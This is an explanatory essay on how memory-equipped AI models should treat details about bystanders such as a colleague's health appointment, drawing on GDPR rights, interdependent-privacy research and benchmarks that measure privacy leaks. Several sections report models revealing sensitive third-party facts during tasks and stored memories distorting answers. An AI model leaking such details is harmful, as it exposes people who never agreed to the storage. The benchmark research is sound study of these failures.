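An assistant can't follow even a clear norm if it can't tell that the norm applies. Maya's screenshot doesn't show whether Priya chose to share the titles of her appointments or never noticed the setting. If the top of the colleague's message is off the screen, the assistant may see "I'm leaving in March" without "please keep this to yourself". The words on the screen often show the subject and the information type, but the assistant has to guess the transmission principle.

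The assistant can at least use the five parameters to check what information it is missing. Since an incomplete description is ambiguous, a cautious system could refuse to store a detail about someone else unless it can identify the terms on which that person shared it. It would then lose some useful facts, and it would still make mistakes when it confidently inferred the wrong setting. Researchers use benchmarks built on the theory to test how well models can fill in the parameters.

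### What the norms imply for Maya's screenshot

Tom's allergy is the kind of fact that people expect a host to remember. The assistant may keep it under his name after Friday, use it for other meals and mention it to restaurants. It should not consider the allergy when Maya asks who could handle a demanding business trip. This norm allows more than minimization, which would require deleting the note unless Maya had set up a continuing purpose. European law, where it applies, still requires Tom's consent.

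The assistant can also keep the sister's number, but she sent it to Maya, so the assistant shouldn't give it to a stranger who asks.

The assistant should retain only the blocked time from Priya's calendar entry, and only while Maya is arranging the dinner. A tactful colleague who noticed the title would act as though she hadn't. But if Priya had told Maya directly, "I'm in treatment on Wednesdays, so please don't book me late," a considerate manager would remember the request, and the assistant could reasonably store "no late meetings for Priya on Wednesdays". Both cases involve the same person and the same illness, so a rule based only on sensitive topics would fail to distinguish them.

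The assistant should not save the resignation on its own initiative. If Maya asks for a private reminder to plan for March, the note should include the condition that came with the news, for example "told in confidence; do not use in anything that others will read". A reminder to "review staffing in March" would serve the same purpose without recording the secret.

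## The case for giving the observed person a say

An assistant can let the user decide, keep only what the task needs or follow the norms of the office without anyone asking Priya. A fourth view holds that she has a claim of her own. The calendar entry is about her, she could lose a project because of it, and she knows best whether the appointment is for treatment or a routine check. On this view, Maya can't give up Priya's privacy by turning on her assistant's memory, though she can give up some of her own.

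Having a say could mean a veto in advance, or only a right to find out later and object. Much of the disagreement is about which is practical.

### Interdependent privacy

The view draws on research into *interdependent privacy*, where one person's privacy depends on what others disclose. The term goes back at least to a 2013 paper by Gergely Biczók and Pern Hui Chia. Other researchers have called much the same thing networked, collective or multi-party privacy, and *Privacy self-management and the issue of privacy externalities* brings these discussions together.

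The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed its personality quiz on Facebook, and the company received data on more than 71 million. Kamleitner and Mitchell, in *Your Data Is My Data*, calculate that each person who took the quiz exposed 263 others on average. Privacy law works poorly in such cases. Sella-Villa (2026), in *The Third-Party Privacy Problem*, attributes this to most privacy laws being based on a one-to-one relationship, which leaves out people who neither use a service nor take part in it.

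Kamleitner and Mitchell ask why people who would normally protect their friends give away their friends' data. Their running example is Jane, who downloads a weather app and lets it read all her contacts. If a stranger in the street asked for her mother's phone number, Jane would probably refuse. They argue that protecting someone else's data takes three steps, each of which depends on the one before:

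1. **Realize** that data is moving. Jane taps "install" and sees no transfer take place.
2. **Recognize** that someone else has a stake in it. Apps ask for "your contacts", which makes the contacts seem like Jane's property.
3. **Respect** that stake by holding the data back, getting the other person's consent, or altering the data so that it no longer exposes them.

Maya fails at the first step because she is looking at the free evenings and doesn't notice that she is also sending Priya's appointment. An assistant reads the whole screenshot, so it could point out that one line concerns a colleague's health. Most of the open models that Hussain, Vincent and colleagues tested in *IDP-Bench* (2026) could at least identify data that belonged to several people.

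The third step doesn't always require asking the person, because there are other ways to respect their stake. An assistant can alter the data instead, for example by storing "Priya is busy on Wednesday afternoon", and doesn't have to contact her.

Kamleitner and Mitchell built their framework from cases they collected over a year from online forums, the media and conversations, so it explains how protection fails but not how often. They also doubt that consumers can handle the responsibility. If users had to get consent for everything their devices collect, nearly everyone would be breaking the rules. They favor measures that shift responsibility away from consumers. For an assistant, that would mean shifting it to the company that designs its memory.

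### What European law gives a bystander

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives these rights to anyone whose personal data a controller handles, whether or not that person is a customer.

Under Article 14, a controller that gets a person's data from someone else must identify itself to that person and say what data it holds, why, for how long and where it got the data. It must do this within a month at most or, if it plans to disclose the data to another recipient, by the time it first does so. Read strictly, this means the company behind Maya's assistant should write to Priya and name Maya as the source.

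In practice, the company would rely on an exception for cases where notice is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It has no contact details for most of the people in its users' notes, and it would have to collect more data about them to contact them. The exception still requires the company to protect these people in other ways, including by publishing the information a notice would contain. But Priya could learn from a public web page only that assistants sometimes hold data about people like her, not that Maya's assistant holds data about her. The exception is also harder to defend when the calendar entry includes her email address.

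The other rights depend on Priya making a request:

- Under Article 15, she can ask whether the company has data about her, get a copy and learn its source. The copy must not adversely affect other people's rights, so the company could withhold parts of Maya's notes.
- Under Article 17, she can have data erased if the company no longer needs it, if it processed the data unlawfully, or if she objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue. A note about her health that met no exception in Article 9 would be unlawful from the start.
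- Under Article 21, she can object to processing based on legitimate interests. The company then has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds, or needs the data for a legal claim.

She can also have a false note corrected, such as one stating that she has cancer when she went for a routine check. The company normally has to answer within a month, free of charge.

If the household exemption covers Maya, Priya has no such rights against her but may still have them against the provider. The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) treats a provider as a possible controller when its AI analyzes a picture with other people in it to answer the wearer's question. It adds that the provider should not rely on users to inform those people. The same reasoning seems to apply to a screenshot. If the employer runs the assistant, Priya's position is simpler because she knows whom to ask and the employer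 knows who she is.

### Can a bystander get a note deleted?

In Europe, bystanders have a legal right to request deletion, even though the settings menus let only Maya open her memory. But such a request is hard to carry out in practice.

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a form that anyone can use, even without an account. Applicants have to provide the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's responses, links to those chats, detailed reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest. Priya should do well on these criteria, because she is a private individual and the information concerns her health. But she has no link to Maya's chats and may not know that they mention her. OpenAI also designed the form for information from ChatGPT's training or web searches, and doesn't mention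 other users' memories.

Anthropic has a notice for non-users whose data it may process incidentally. Depending on where they live, they may be able to access, correct or delete their data, or object to its use, once Anthropic has confirmed their identity. The notice is mostly about training data. It describes the deletion right as covering data "collected from you", but the assistant collected Priya's entry from Maya. Article 17 has no such limit, so the wording shouldn't block a European request, but it suggests that nobody considered notes stored in someone else's assistant memory.

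These rights may also weaken. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) reports on a study of the Digital Omnibus by the European Trade Union Institute. The proposal could let companies resist access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Priya could easily have that purpose if she lost a project and suspected that her manager's assistant had brought up her illness. The study applied the proposed rules to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the company's algorithms affected their work, and an Amsterdam court largely backed such claims in 2023. According to the study, a similar result would be harder to achieve under the new rules. The institute speaks for workers, and Parliament could still change the text, but the proposal poses a clear risk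 to someone in Priya's position.

### Recognizing the person to forget

To grant Priya's request, the provider would first have to find the notes about her. These may call her "Priya", "P." or "my report who is in treatment", while other users' notes mention other people named Priya. Participants in a privacy hackathon that OpenAI (2026) organized in Dublin called this the core problem in handling such requests. One team proposed using language models to build a graph that links each piece of data to the right person, and illustrated it with a small network showing which colleagues work together. Such a graph would make deletion more reliable, but it would also be a directory of people who never used the product, which is much more intrusive than scattered notes. The proposal was the team's own, not OpenAI policy.

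Deleting the notes may not be enough either, because Maya's assistant could write the same note the next time it opens the calendar. To prevent this, the system has to keep a record that Priya doesn't want notes kept about her. OpenAI faced a similar problem when someone complained about false personal data in ChatGPT's answers. According to The Decoder, the company could block requests that contained the person's name, but could not correct one fact without affecting all the other information about them. Such a block requires the system to keep the name.

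The company also has to check that the request really comes from Priya. Otherwise, a former partner could pose as her to learn what Maya's assistant has stored about her. But Priya may then have to send a government ID to a company she has never dealt with, just to remove one line about an appointment. The GDPR allows a company to ask for more information when it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, which is less demanding than requiring a passport from everyone.

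Article 11 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* settles part of the conflict. A controller that doesn't need to identify people for its own purposes has no duty to keep or collect identifying data just to comply with the law. If it can show that it can't identify a person, the rights of access, correction and erasure don't apply unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. Priya could do so by naming her manager and giving her work email address.

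This rule works well for a note that "one guest can't eat peanuts", since the assistant shouldn't add Tom's name just so he can find the note later. It is a poor excuse for a provider that stores Priya's name and a description of her job. The provider might truthfully say that it can't tell which of many Priyas is asking, but it created that problem by choosing to store names.

One technical answer is for the provider to store a code made from Priya's email address instead of her name. Each user's memory system could compare that code with codes for the people in new notes, and the provider would hold no readable list of people who had objected. The code would still be personal data, because anyone with the key and her address could produce it again, and the comparison would miss notes that use only a first name. White reports that the Council's draft of the Omnibus would add standards for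 *pseudonymization*, the legal term for such coding, which might clarify how well a provider has to protect the codes.

A better answer is to mark the information instead of the person. A calendar app could label private appointments "do not store", and an assistant could obey the label without knowing whose appointments they were. Article 21(5) already lets people object "by automated means using technical specifications" when they use online services, although it is unclear whether this covers someone else's assistant. Priya would still have to trust the assistant to follow the label. The simplest way to avoid recognizing her is never to write the note.

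### What bystanders want and what devices offer

Most of the evidence on what bystanders want concerns cameras. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, cites a representative survey of people aged 16 and over. Of the respondents, 76% don't want other people's smart glasses to record them, 82% consider a clearly visible recording signal important, and 43% have used such glasses or would like to. If the same people answered both questions about recording and use, at least 19% are open to wearing the glasses but don't want to be recorded by them. Many users therefore seem to accept the bystander's claim when they are the bystander.

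In France, 67% of respondents to a January 2026 survey by the privacy regulator CNIL saw smart glasses as a threat to privacy, according to a leaflet from its Polish counterpart, UODO. This survey and the Chinese one by Wang and colleagues are about cameras, which people can at least sometimes see.

Manufacturers have mostly responded with indicator lights, and the results are mixed. TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* reports that wearers can no longer cover the light and keep recording. But a German privacy agency found the light hard to see outdoors, especially in direct sunlight. According to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*, the EDPB wants bright lights, sounds or voice cues. Even a perfect light would show only that the camera is on, not whether the assistant will remember anything.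 An assistant that reads a screen has no light that Priya could see.

Doorbell cameras have been around for longer, and their record is discouraging. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) examines the privacy policies of 20 brands. By its ratings, 11 clearly acknowledge that the devices record bystanders. None fully provides a way to inform bystanders and let them object, and only eight do so in part. Many make this the owner's responsibility. EZVIZ, for example, has its customers promise that they have the approval of anyone whose information they submit. Companies that make assistants could easily copy this approach, since adding a sentence to the terms takes much less work than building a new feature.

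Some laws require consent in advance. American federal law lets people record a conversation they take part in, but California and several other states require everyone's consent when the conversation is confidential. Illinois requires a company to get written permission before it collects a faceprint or voiceprint. These laws matter for meeting notes and wearable microphones, but they mostly don't apply to a calendar entry, which is neither a conversation nor a biometric. Courts can also step in afterwards. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), a woman could sue over her neighbor's cameras because she knew about them, and a British court sided with her. The cameras could pick up sound from as far as 20 meters away.

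Biometric law also complicates making camera glasses that blur everyone who has opted out, because the glasses would have to compare each passing face with a list. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* reports the regulator's view that face recognition would bring both the wearer and Meta under the strict rules of Article 9. Blurring the people who object could therefore require consent from everyone else in the street.

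The messaging app Signal avoids this problem by blocking the capture itself. In May 2025, it began hiding its Windows 11 chats from screenshots by default so that Microsoft's Recall could not store them. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that the app sets a flag that film companies use to stop people from copying movies, which makes any screenshot of the window come out blank. The block works without Signal having to know who anyone is. If Maya's colleague had sent his resignation through Signal, her screenshot would not have shown it.

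The block can interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision, and it stops Maya from taking screenshots for ordinary reasons, so Signal lets users turn it off after a warning. It also gives the colleague less control than it seems to. Signal's *Screen Security* states that the setting prevents screenshots only on the user's own device, so whether his message is protected depends on Maya's settings. jlund wanted Microsoft to give app developers finer controls. A label that let an assistant read a message but not store it would suit Maya's case better, because a blank calendar would hide the free evenings too.

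### Too many requests and too much disclosure

The practical objection to consent is that an assistant observes too many people. One morning of Maya's email could involve dozens of people, and each would receive requests from the assistants of everyone they write to. Most would ignore the requests or agree to everything. Requiring consent would most hurt people who rely on an assistant because of a disability. The EDPB lists hazard warnings and audio help among the uses of smart glasses, and a blind wearer can't ask everyone in a room for permission before having the room described.

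Notifying the observed person can also expose the user. If Maya asked her assistant about leaving her husband, telling him that it had saved information about him would reveal her plans. Notifying someone who was harassing her could put her in danger. Even an honest answer to an access request can disclose that a particular user has been writing about the person who asked. Letting the observed person delete information can also be unfair to the user. Maya's account of her mother's illness is partly about Maya, so her mother shouldn't automatically be able to erase it.

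These are good objections to asking everyone about everything, but they don't show that the observed person should have no say. The amount of say can depend on what the assistant keeps:

| What the assistant does | What the observed person gets |
|---|---|
| Uses a detail for the current task and keeps nothing | No individual notice |
| Keeps an ordinary detail that the person gave the user | Correction or deletion on request |
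| Keeps a sensitive or confidential detail under the person's name | A choice beforehand, which the user can offer in conversation |
| Keeps evidence of threats or abuse because the user asked | No notice and no veto |

Most of what an assistant sees would fall under the first row, so people would rarely receive a request. When one is necessary, Maya can make it herself, which avoids a strange email from a company and lets her decide whether to raise the subject. If she would rather not ask, the assistant doesn't keep the detail. The last row fits the GDPR's exceptions for legal claims. The second row requires less than a strict reading of Article 14, and a provider would have to defend it under the disproportionate-effort exception.

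### What each person could ask for

Tom is the easiest to ask, and he can change his mind later. Asking him is slightly more work for the host than following office norms, but it also lets Tom mention that a restaurant has to avoid traces of peanut as well.

Maya's sister effectively had her say when she sent the number. She should still be able to withdraw the number later, for example if she changed it to get away from someone and worries about where the new one is stored. Maya can delete it without the provider's help, as long as the assistant shows her every copy.

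In Priya's case, the assistant should again keep no note of the appointment. It also shouldn't message her to ask for permission, because she may have shared the entry by mistake and the message would start a conversation she didn't want. If she later tells Maya that she would like her Wednesdays kept free, she can also decide whether the assistant stores the reason. If the assistant has already saved the appointment and Priya asks it to delete the note, it should do so even if Maya wants to keep it.

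The colleague has already stated his terms, and asking him again would only worry him. It is harder to decide how much say he should have over Maya's own reminder about March. He might prefer that she write nothing down, but she has a team to run, so it seems fair for her to keep a reminder that leaves out his name and his plans.

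## Does the harm begin at storage or at disclosure?

An assistant could meet many of these claims without forgetting anything. It could keep Priya's oncology entry and never bring it up. If people lose privacy only when someone learns about them, this would protect Priya as well as deletion would, and the entry would still be there if Maya ever needed it for a good reason. But if keeping the entry is itself a harm, or a risk that lasts as long as the entry does, the assistant should delete it.

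The answer affects how engineers should build the system. A *write gate* is a rule or model that controls what may enter the memory store. A *read gate* controls which stored items the assistant may use for a given task or audience. If only disclosure harms people, a good read gate is enough. Otherwise, the assistant also needs a write gate.

### Whether an unread note harms anyone

*Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of access to personal information. *Weak access* is acquiring the information, as a street camera does. *Strong access* requires someone to perceive or understand it. Strong access can be bad in itself, because people care about who knows what about them, while weak access matters because of what it can lead to. A note about Priya that no human reads seems to involve only weak access, which favors the read gate.

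But the assistant's own reading might count as strong access. Register and colleagues consider two tests for this. One requires an observer to understand what the information means, which they think AI agents may be able to do relatively soon. The other requires conscious experience, which they consider less likely but possible. If an assistant passed whichever test is right, Priya would lose some privacy to the assistant itself.

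Even then, the loss would begin when the assistant read the screenshot and understood the entry, before it wrote any note. Deleting the note would stop the assistant from reading the entry again, but it wouldn't undo the first reading. This argument therefore supports masking the screen more than it supports forgetting.

A stored detail can also do harm without anyone disclosing it. Register and colleagues point out that an algorithm can use personal information to reject a job application with no human involved. The oncology note could keep Priya off the long project even if the assistant never mentioned it. A filter that checks only the assistant's replies would miss this, so the read gate has to control what the model sees before it answers.

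Storage alone also does some harm. People who know that others may access their information tend to hold back, even if nobody repeats it. People also have less control over their lives if they can't influence what information others keep about them. These harms are hard to measure and probably small for a single unread note. The case for forgetting depends more on how often stored details are disclosed.

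### How often stored details reach the wrong place

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep remembered facts about a user out of messages where they don't belong. They invented ten users, each with about 147 personal facts covering health, money, work, relationships and five other areas. The model received all of a user's facts as memories, along with a task such as writing to a landlord, a doctor or a loan officer. Each user had about 46 of these tasks.

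The same fact could be necessary in one message and inappropriate in another. GPT-5 labeled each pairing of fact and message from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. Mireshghallah and colleagues used only the labels on which all three agreed. On average, about 7 of the facts were necessary in a message and about 84 were inappropriate.

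The paper's main measure counts a fact as violated if the model reveals it even once where it shouldn't, across five attempts at every task. By this measure, the eight models violated between 14.8% of the facts (GPT-4o) and 69.1% (Qwen-3 32B). GPT-4o did well partly by saying little, since it included only 43.9% of the facts the messages needed.

These percentages describe what happens over long use, not in a typical message. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 violated 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. With five attempts per task, the figure reached 25.1%. If a model has probability *p* of revealing a fact on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* attempts is

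*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the read gate and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches 33% after 40 attempts. A read gate that looks reliable in a single test can therefore fail during the months that an assistant keeps a note.

In another experiment, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts constant while adding more facts that the messages should omit. Violations rose steadily, but the messages included no more of the necessary facts. This is good evidence for forgetting, because the extra facts gave the model more to reveal without helping with the task. Some of them might have helped with other tasks, but Priya's appointment is much less likely to do so than a fact about Maya.

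In CIMemories, the person who shouldn't see the information is someone the user writes to. *PersistBench* instead tests whether a model's memories inappropriately affect its answers to the user. In 200 of its cases, the model's memories include details from one area of life and the user asks about another. A case counts as a failure if a memory clearly distorts at least one of three answers. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, and individual rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3.

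These rates overstate everyday risk because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail. When they randomly swapped memories between cases, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12. Models seem to fail mainly when a memory looks relevant to the question. An illness has an obvious connection to the question of who can take on more work, and as Priya's manager, Maya would be the one to ask it.

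Both benchmarks used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better. A newer test shows a problem that is harder to solve by making models more tactful. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 fictional histories in which a secret can be inferred only by combining information from several sessions. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment and later the code used to book it. In another session, the assistant comes across a directory showing that the code belongs to a counseling program. If it is then asked for a packing list, the assistant could reveal that the user is attending counseling.

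Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems with a small model told not to volunteer private facts. Depending on the memory system, the model stated the full secret in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. A write gate that checked each item separately would probably let every piece of the secret through, since none is sensitive on its own. But keeping less still seems to help, since LangMem, the system with the lowest rate, also most often failed to give the model all the pieces.

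### Evidence for controlling use

A read gate doesn't have to rely on the model's judgment. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes a rule based on who was present when the assistant recorded a fact. The assistant may use fact *F* in conversation *C* only if

*V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)*

*V(C)* is the set of people who can see the current conversation, and *Aud(F)* is the set who were present when the assistant recorded the fact. Everyone in *V(C)* must also be in *Aud(F)*. If the system can't tell who is present, it uses only public facts.

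This would work well for the resignation. Because the colleague told only Maya, the software would leave his message out of the model's input when she asks the assistant to write in the team chat, so the model couldn't reveal it.

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, and no forbidden fact entered the model's context in any of them. The comparison system included the forbidden facts by construction, so this test couldn't show how often an ordinary assistant would leak. Liu's follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), instead compared the rule with ordinary search by relevance, using 10,000 generated histories. Search put forbidden items into 82% of the contexts it assembled, while the rule put them into none of 200,000. The rule also found more of the facts that people were entitled to see, because facts about others no longer crowded them out. The histories were designed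 to create conflicts between relevance and permission, so the 82% isn't an estimate of how often real assistants leak.

The rule protects Priya much less. Maya, as the user, belongs to every audience, so she can still receive the oncology note when she asks about staffing on her own. If the assistant recorded the note during a private session with Maya, the rule would even keep it out of a conversation that included Priya. Liu's paper does not cover physical erasure or the norms within a single audience.

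An instruction to the model can also help. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users with personal attributes drawn from US census data, each of whom had 80 sessions with an assistant. The assistant summarized every session in both conditions, but could consult its memory during conversations in only one. The researchers measured *leakage*, roughly the share of 24 attributes, such as income and disability, that a model could correctly infer from all the summaries.

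By the later sessions, leakage was higher when the assistant consulted its memory. The assistant would mention or assume something from an earlier session, the user would confirm it or let it pass, and the next summary would include it, so a hint could become a recorded fact. Refusing to discuss an attribute didn't reliably help. After a refusal, the model became more likely to predict a sensitive value, such as having no health insurance, whether or not it was true.

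Kaneko and colleagues then told the assistant not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm any attribute unless the user raised it. In the two models they tested this way, leakage fell to about the level measured without memory. The replies stayed just as helpful and kept most of their improved continuity with earlier sessions. Anonymizing the summaries before storage also reduced leakage, but it removed most of that continuity.

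This favors controlling how the assistant uses its memory, since a short instruction worked better than altering the memory. Mireshghallah and colleagues had less success with prompts. When they told GPT-5 to be more careful, it also left out facts that the messages needed. This may be because their messages required some personal facts, so the model had to choose among them, whereas Kaneko and colleagues' assistant could wait for the user to raise a subject. The instruction "Don't bring up other people's health unless the user does" is closer to Kaneko and colleagues' instruction, which was easier to follow.

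However, the subjects were simulated users and eight people in a pilot, and the attributes were their own. A third party like Priya can't confirm or correct anything because she isn't in the conversation, though Maya might confirm Priya's cancer for her by not correcting a remark that assumes it. The quality lost through anonymization also matters less here, because Maya would hardly notice if her assistant forgot Priya's diagnosis, whereas an assistant that forgets its user's job becomes noticeably worse.

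Controls that depend on a model can also fail when the model changes. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning, or further training, can make a model worse at judging which memories belong in which context. For example, a model trained to be more helpful might mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A note about Priya could remain in memory long after an update replaced the model that handled it tactfully. Liu's rule is safer in this respect because ordinary software enforces it before anything reaches the model.

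### Exposure that a read gate cannot stop

A read gate governs only how the assistant uses its memory. Courts, thieves and the provider itself can reach the data by other routes.

In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats in the same dispute that led to that year's retention order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the chats came from a random sample covering December 2022 to November 2024, and most business products were exempt. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the news organizations and produce only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court rejected this offer.

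Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards that the judge relied on. The parties had cut the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the other side could use the chats. A second judge upheld the decision in January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that the first judge had adequately weighed "ChatGPT users' privacy interests". The quoted passage doesn't mention the people whom users had written about, who had no practical way to find out whether they were in the sample.

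Any one chat had only a small chance of being selected, at most about 1 in 500 if there were at least ten billion in total. But a court can order more logs later, and in March 2026 the court demanded another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Courts can also ask for one person's chats. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a US judge ordered the release of chats linked to a school shooting that killed eight people in British Columbia, with most redactions removed. Keeping such records can preserve important evidence, but they could also expose relatives or acquaintances who had nothing to do with the crime.

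Deleting data also carries risk once a lawsuit has begun. In July 2026, the news organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI, which they accused of deleting chat logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A provider doesn't face this risk for details it never recorded.

These orders concerned chat logs, so they support forgetting only indirectly. If Maya's screenshot is still in a saved chat, deleting the note about Priya wouldn't stop a court from obtaining it. Forgetting helps more when the note would outlast its source, as Chronicle's text summaries outlast its six-hour recordings.

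A read gate wouldn't stop a thief who copied the memory store either. Kaneko and colleagues' measure of leakage fits this case because they assume someone has obtained the whole record. They also found that stronger models could infer more from the same records, so a store stolen today could reveal more about the people in it as models improve.

The provider's staff and contractors may also have access. In a proposed class action from September 2026, two ChatGPT users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A read gate between the assistant and its memory would not prevent such reviews.

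Providers can also find new uses for what they have stored, such as selecting advertisements in ChatGPT. This could affect Priya even if no advertiser reads the note about her. If Maya started seeing advertisements for cancer support services, she might guess why.

Users may have agreed to such changes, at least formally. In a separate privacy case, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). That argument wouldn't work against Priya, who never accepted the terms.

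### The balance for a bystander

Storing many of Maya's own details behind a good read gate can be reasonable, because she gets better help, can inspect at least part of the memory, and may notice when a reply includes something it shouldn't. Priya gets almost no benefit from the oncology note and probably wouldn't know if it had affected a decision about her. A leak rate that Maya might accept for herself could therefore be too high for Priya.

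None of these experiments separately measured leaks about bystanders. CIMemories and the census simulations concern users' own attributes, and Liu's histories are about people who take part in the conversations. Models might disclose bystanders' details less often, or more often because nobody in the conversation has a reason to object. The evidence shows that stored details can leak in ordinary use, but it doesn't give a reliable rate for someone like Priya.

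Supporters of read gates can fairly reply that write gates make mistakes too. A write gate might discard Tom's allergy or the first message in a campaign of harassment, and it can't filter out every harmless-looking item that will later reveal a secret when combined with others. Still, these mistakes are usually easier to repair than a leak, because the assistant can often look the detail up again.

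Relying on the read gate alone also makes the assistant less useful to the user. *PersistBench* tested showing the model only memories that closely matched the question. The strictest setting ended leakage between areas of life, but the failure rate on questions that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%. Using a second model to select memories cut leakage from 50% to 31% and raised the failure rate on questions that needed a memory from 19% to 27%. If the store held fewer details that the assistant should never use, the read gate could be less strict with the rest.

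The write gate should therefore block Priya's diagnosis, because even a small risk to her outweighs the tiny benefit of keeping it. But if Tom agrees to the note about his allergy, the assistant can store it and the read gate can release it only for meals. A read gate also suits messages that a user has saved as evidence of harassment, since the user has a strong interest in restricting them to people who need to see them.

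## Can a model tell which details about others to keep?

To block Priya's diagnosis but admit Tom's allergy, a write gate must distinguish between them even though both are health details. Data minimization requires judging what the task needs, and contextual integrity requires judging the terms on which someone shared the detail. In practice, a language model would have to make these judgments for every item on the screen.

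If models can't reliably tell which details to keep, cruder methods look better. A fixed rule such as "never store health details about anyone except the user" would keep the assistant from storing Tom's allergy even if he wanted Maya to have it on record, but the rule would be predictable. Asking Maya each time also has drawbacks, but a person would make the decision.

### Noticing other people in the data

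Hussain and colleagues tested whether models understand that data can concern several people. They used a language model to write 97 short scenarios in which someone is about to share a group photo, meeting notes, a calendar entry or something similar. They asked eight open models nine questions about each scenario, at three levels: the facts of the situation, including who else the data concerned; whether the data belonged to more than one person; and whether sharing it would be appropriate.

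Six of the eight models scored above 90% on the second level, so most could recognize shared data when asked about it. But seven scored below 74% at naming the other people whose information the data would expose. Such mistakes would matter in a memory store, because a note about Priya's treatment filed under a colleague's name would be false about the colleague and hard for Priya to get deleted.

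On the third level, five models scored below about 77%, while the two largest Qwen models reached 91% to 96%. These scores are hard to interpret because the correct answer was always "no", so a model that objected to all sharing would have received full marks. In a small rerun with 17 new scenarios, the smallest model scored 0% on identifying whether the data belonged to several people and 100% on judging whether sharing it was appropriate.

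Hussain and colleagues found that models judged appropriateness with 76.9% accuracy overall. Accuracy was almost the same (77.3%) in scenarios where the model had consistently named the other people correctly. It rose to 82.9% where the model had consistently described what the data would reveal about them, but that may be because larger models did better on both questions. Many of the "no" answers probably came from general caution. The eight models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

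### Answering and acting

A model can answer a question about privacy correctly and still share information it shouldn't when carrying out a task. This finding goes back to PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark by Yijia Shao and colleagues. They turned 493 privacy norms into short stories and simulated agent tasks, then compared models' answers about sharing with their actions. Hussain and colleagues report that the answers did not reliably predict the actions, and that even GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in more than a quarter of interactions.

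*AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested the same problem with agents that operated real web software. Its 246 tasks used private copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers work on code together. The agent received an instruction along with a conversation, email thread or set of notes that mixed necessary details with sensitive ones it didn't need. In one task, colleagues discuss a code change and also mention Rachel's upcoming absence. The agent only had to approve the change with a short comment, but it also mentioned the absence. Rachel is in much the same position as Priya, though the results don't separate third parties from users.

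Leakage ranged from 10% of tasks for an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for GPT-4o mini. Instructions about data minimization, with worked examples, lowered leakage to between 6% and 18% but also reduced task completion by 2 to 6 percentage points. Most leaks happened when the agent had to write at length. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that required a forum post, compared with 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A model that writes memories also produces free text, so it may be prone to similar leaks.

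Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked five of the models directly whether sharing the sensitive details would be acceptable. They report that the models looked far better when questioned than when acting, but their comparison seems to contain an error. The figures it gives for behavior are identical to the task-completion rates in the main results. Using the privacy scores instead produces a more mixed picture:

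| Model | Correct when asked | No leak when acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 88% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 75% | 88% |

The gap between how models answer and how they act is large for two models and negligible for a third, and both Llama models acted better than their answers suggested. This is still a good reason not to judge an assistant by a questionnaire, since its behavior can be better or worse than its answers.

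### Have newer models improved?

*Privacy in Action* (2025) measured leak rates of 33% for GPT-4o and 29% for GPT-4.5 on PrivacyLens's simulated tasks. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) rebuilt 389 of the PrivacyLens scenarios with working email, chat and calendar services. Leak rates for the five models tested ranged from 33% for GPT-5.4 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two setups differ too much to show that models have become worse, but leaks were still common in the later test.

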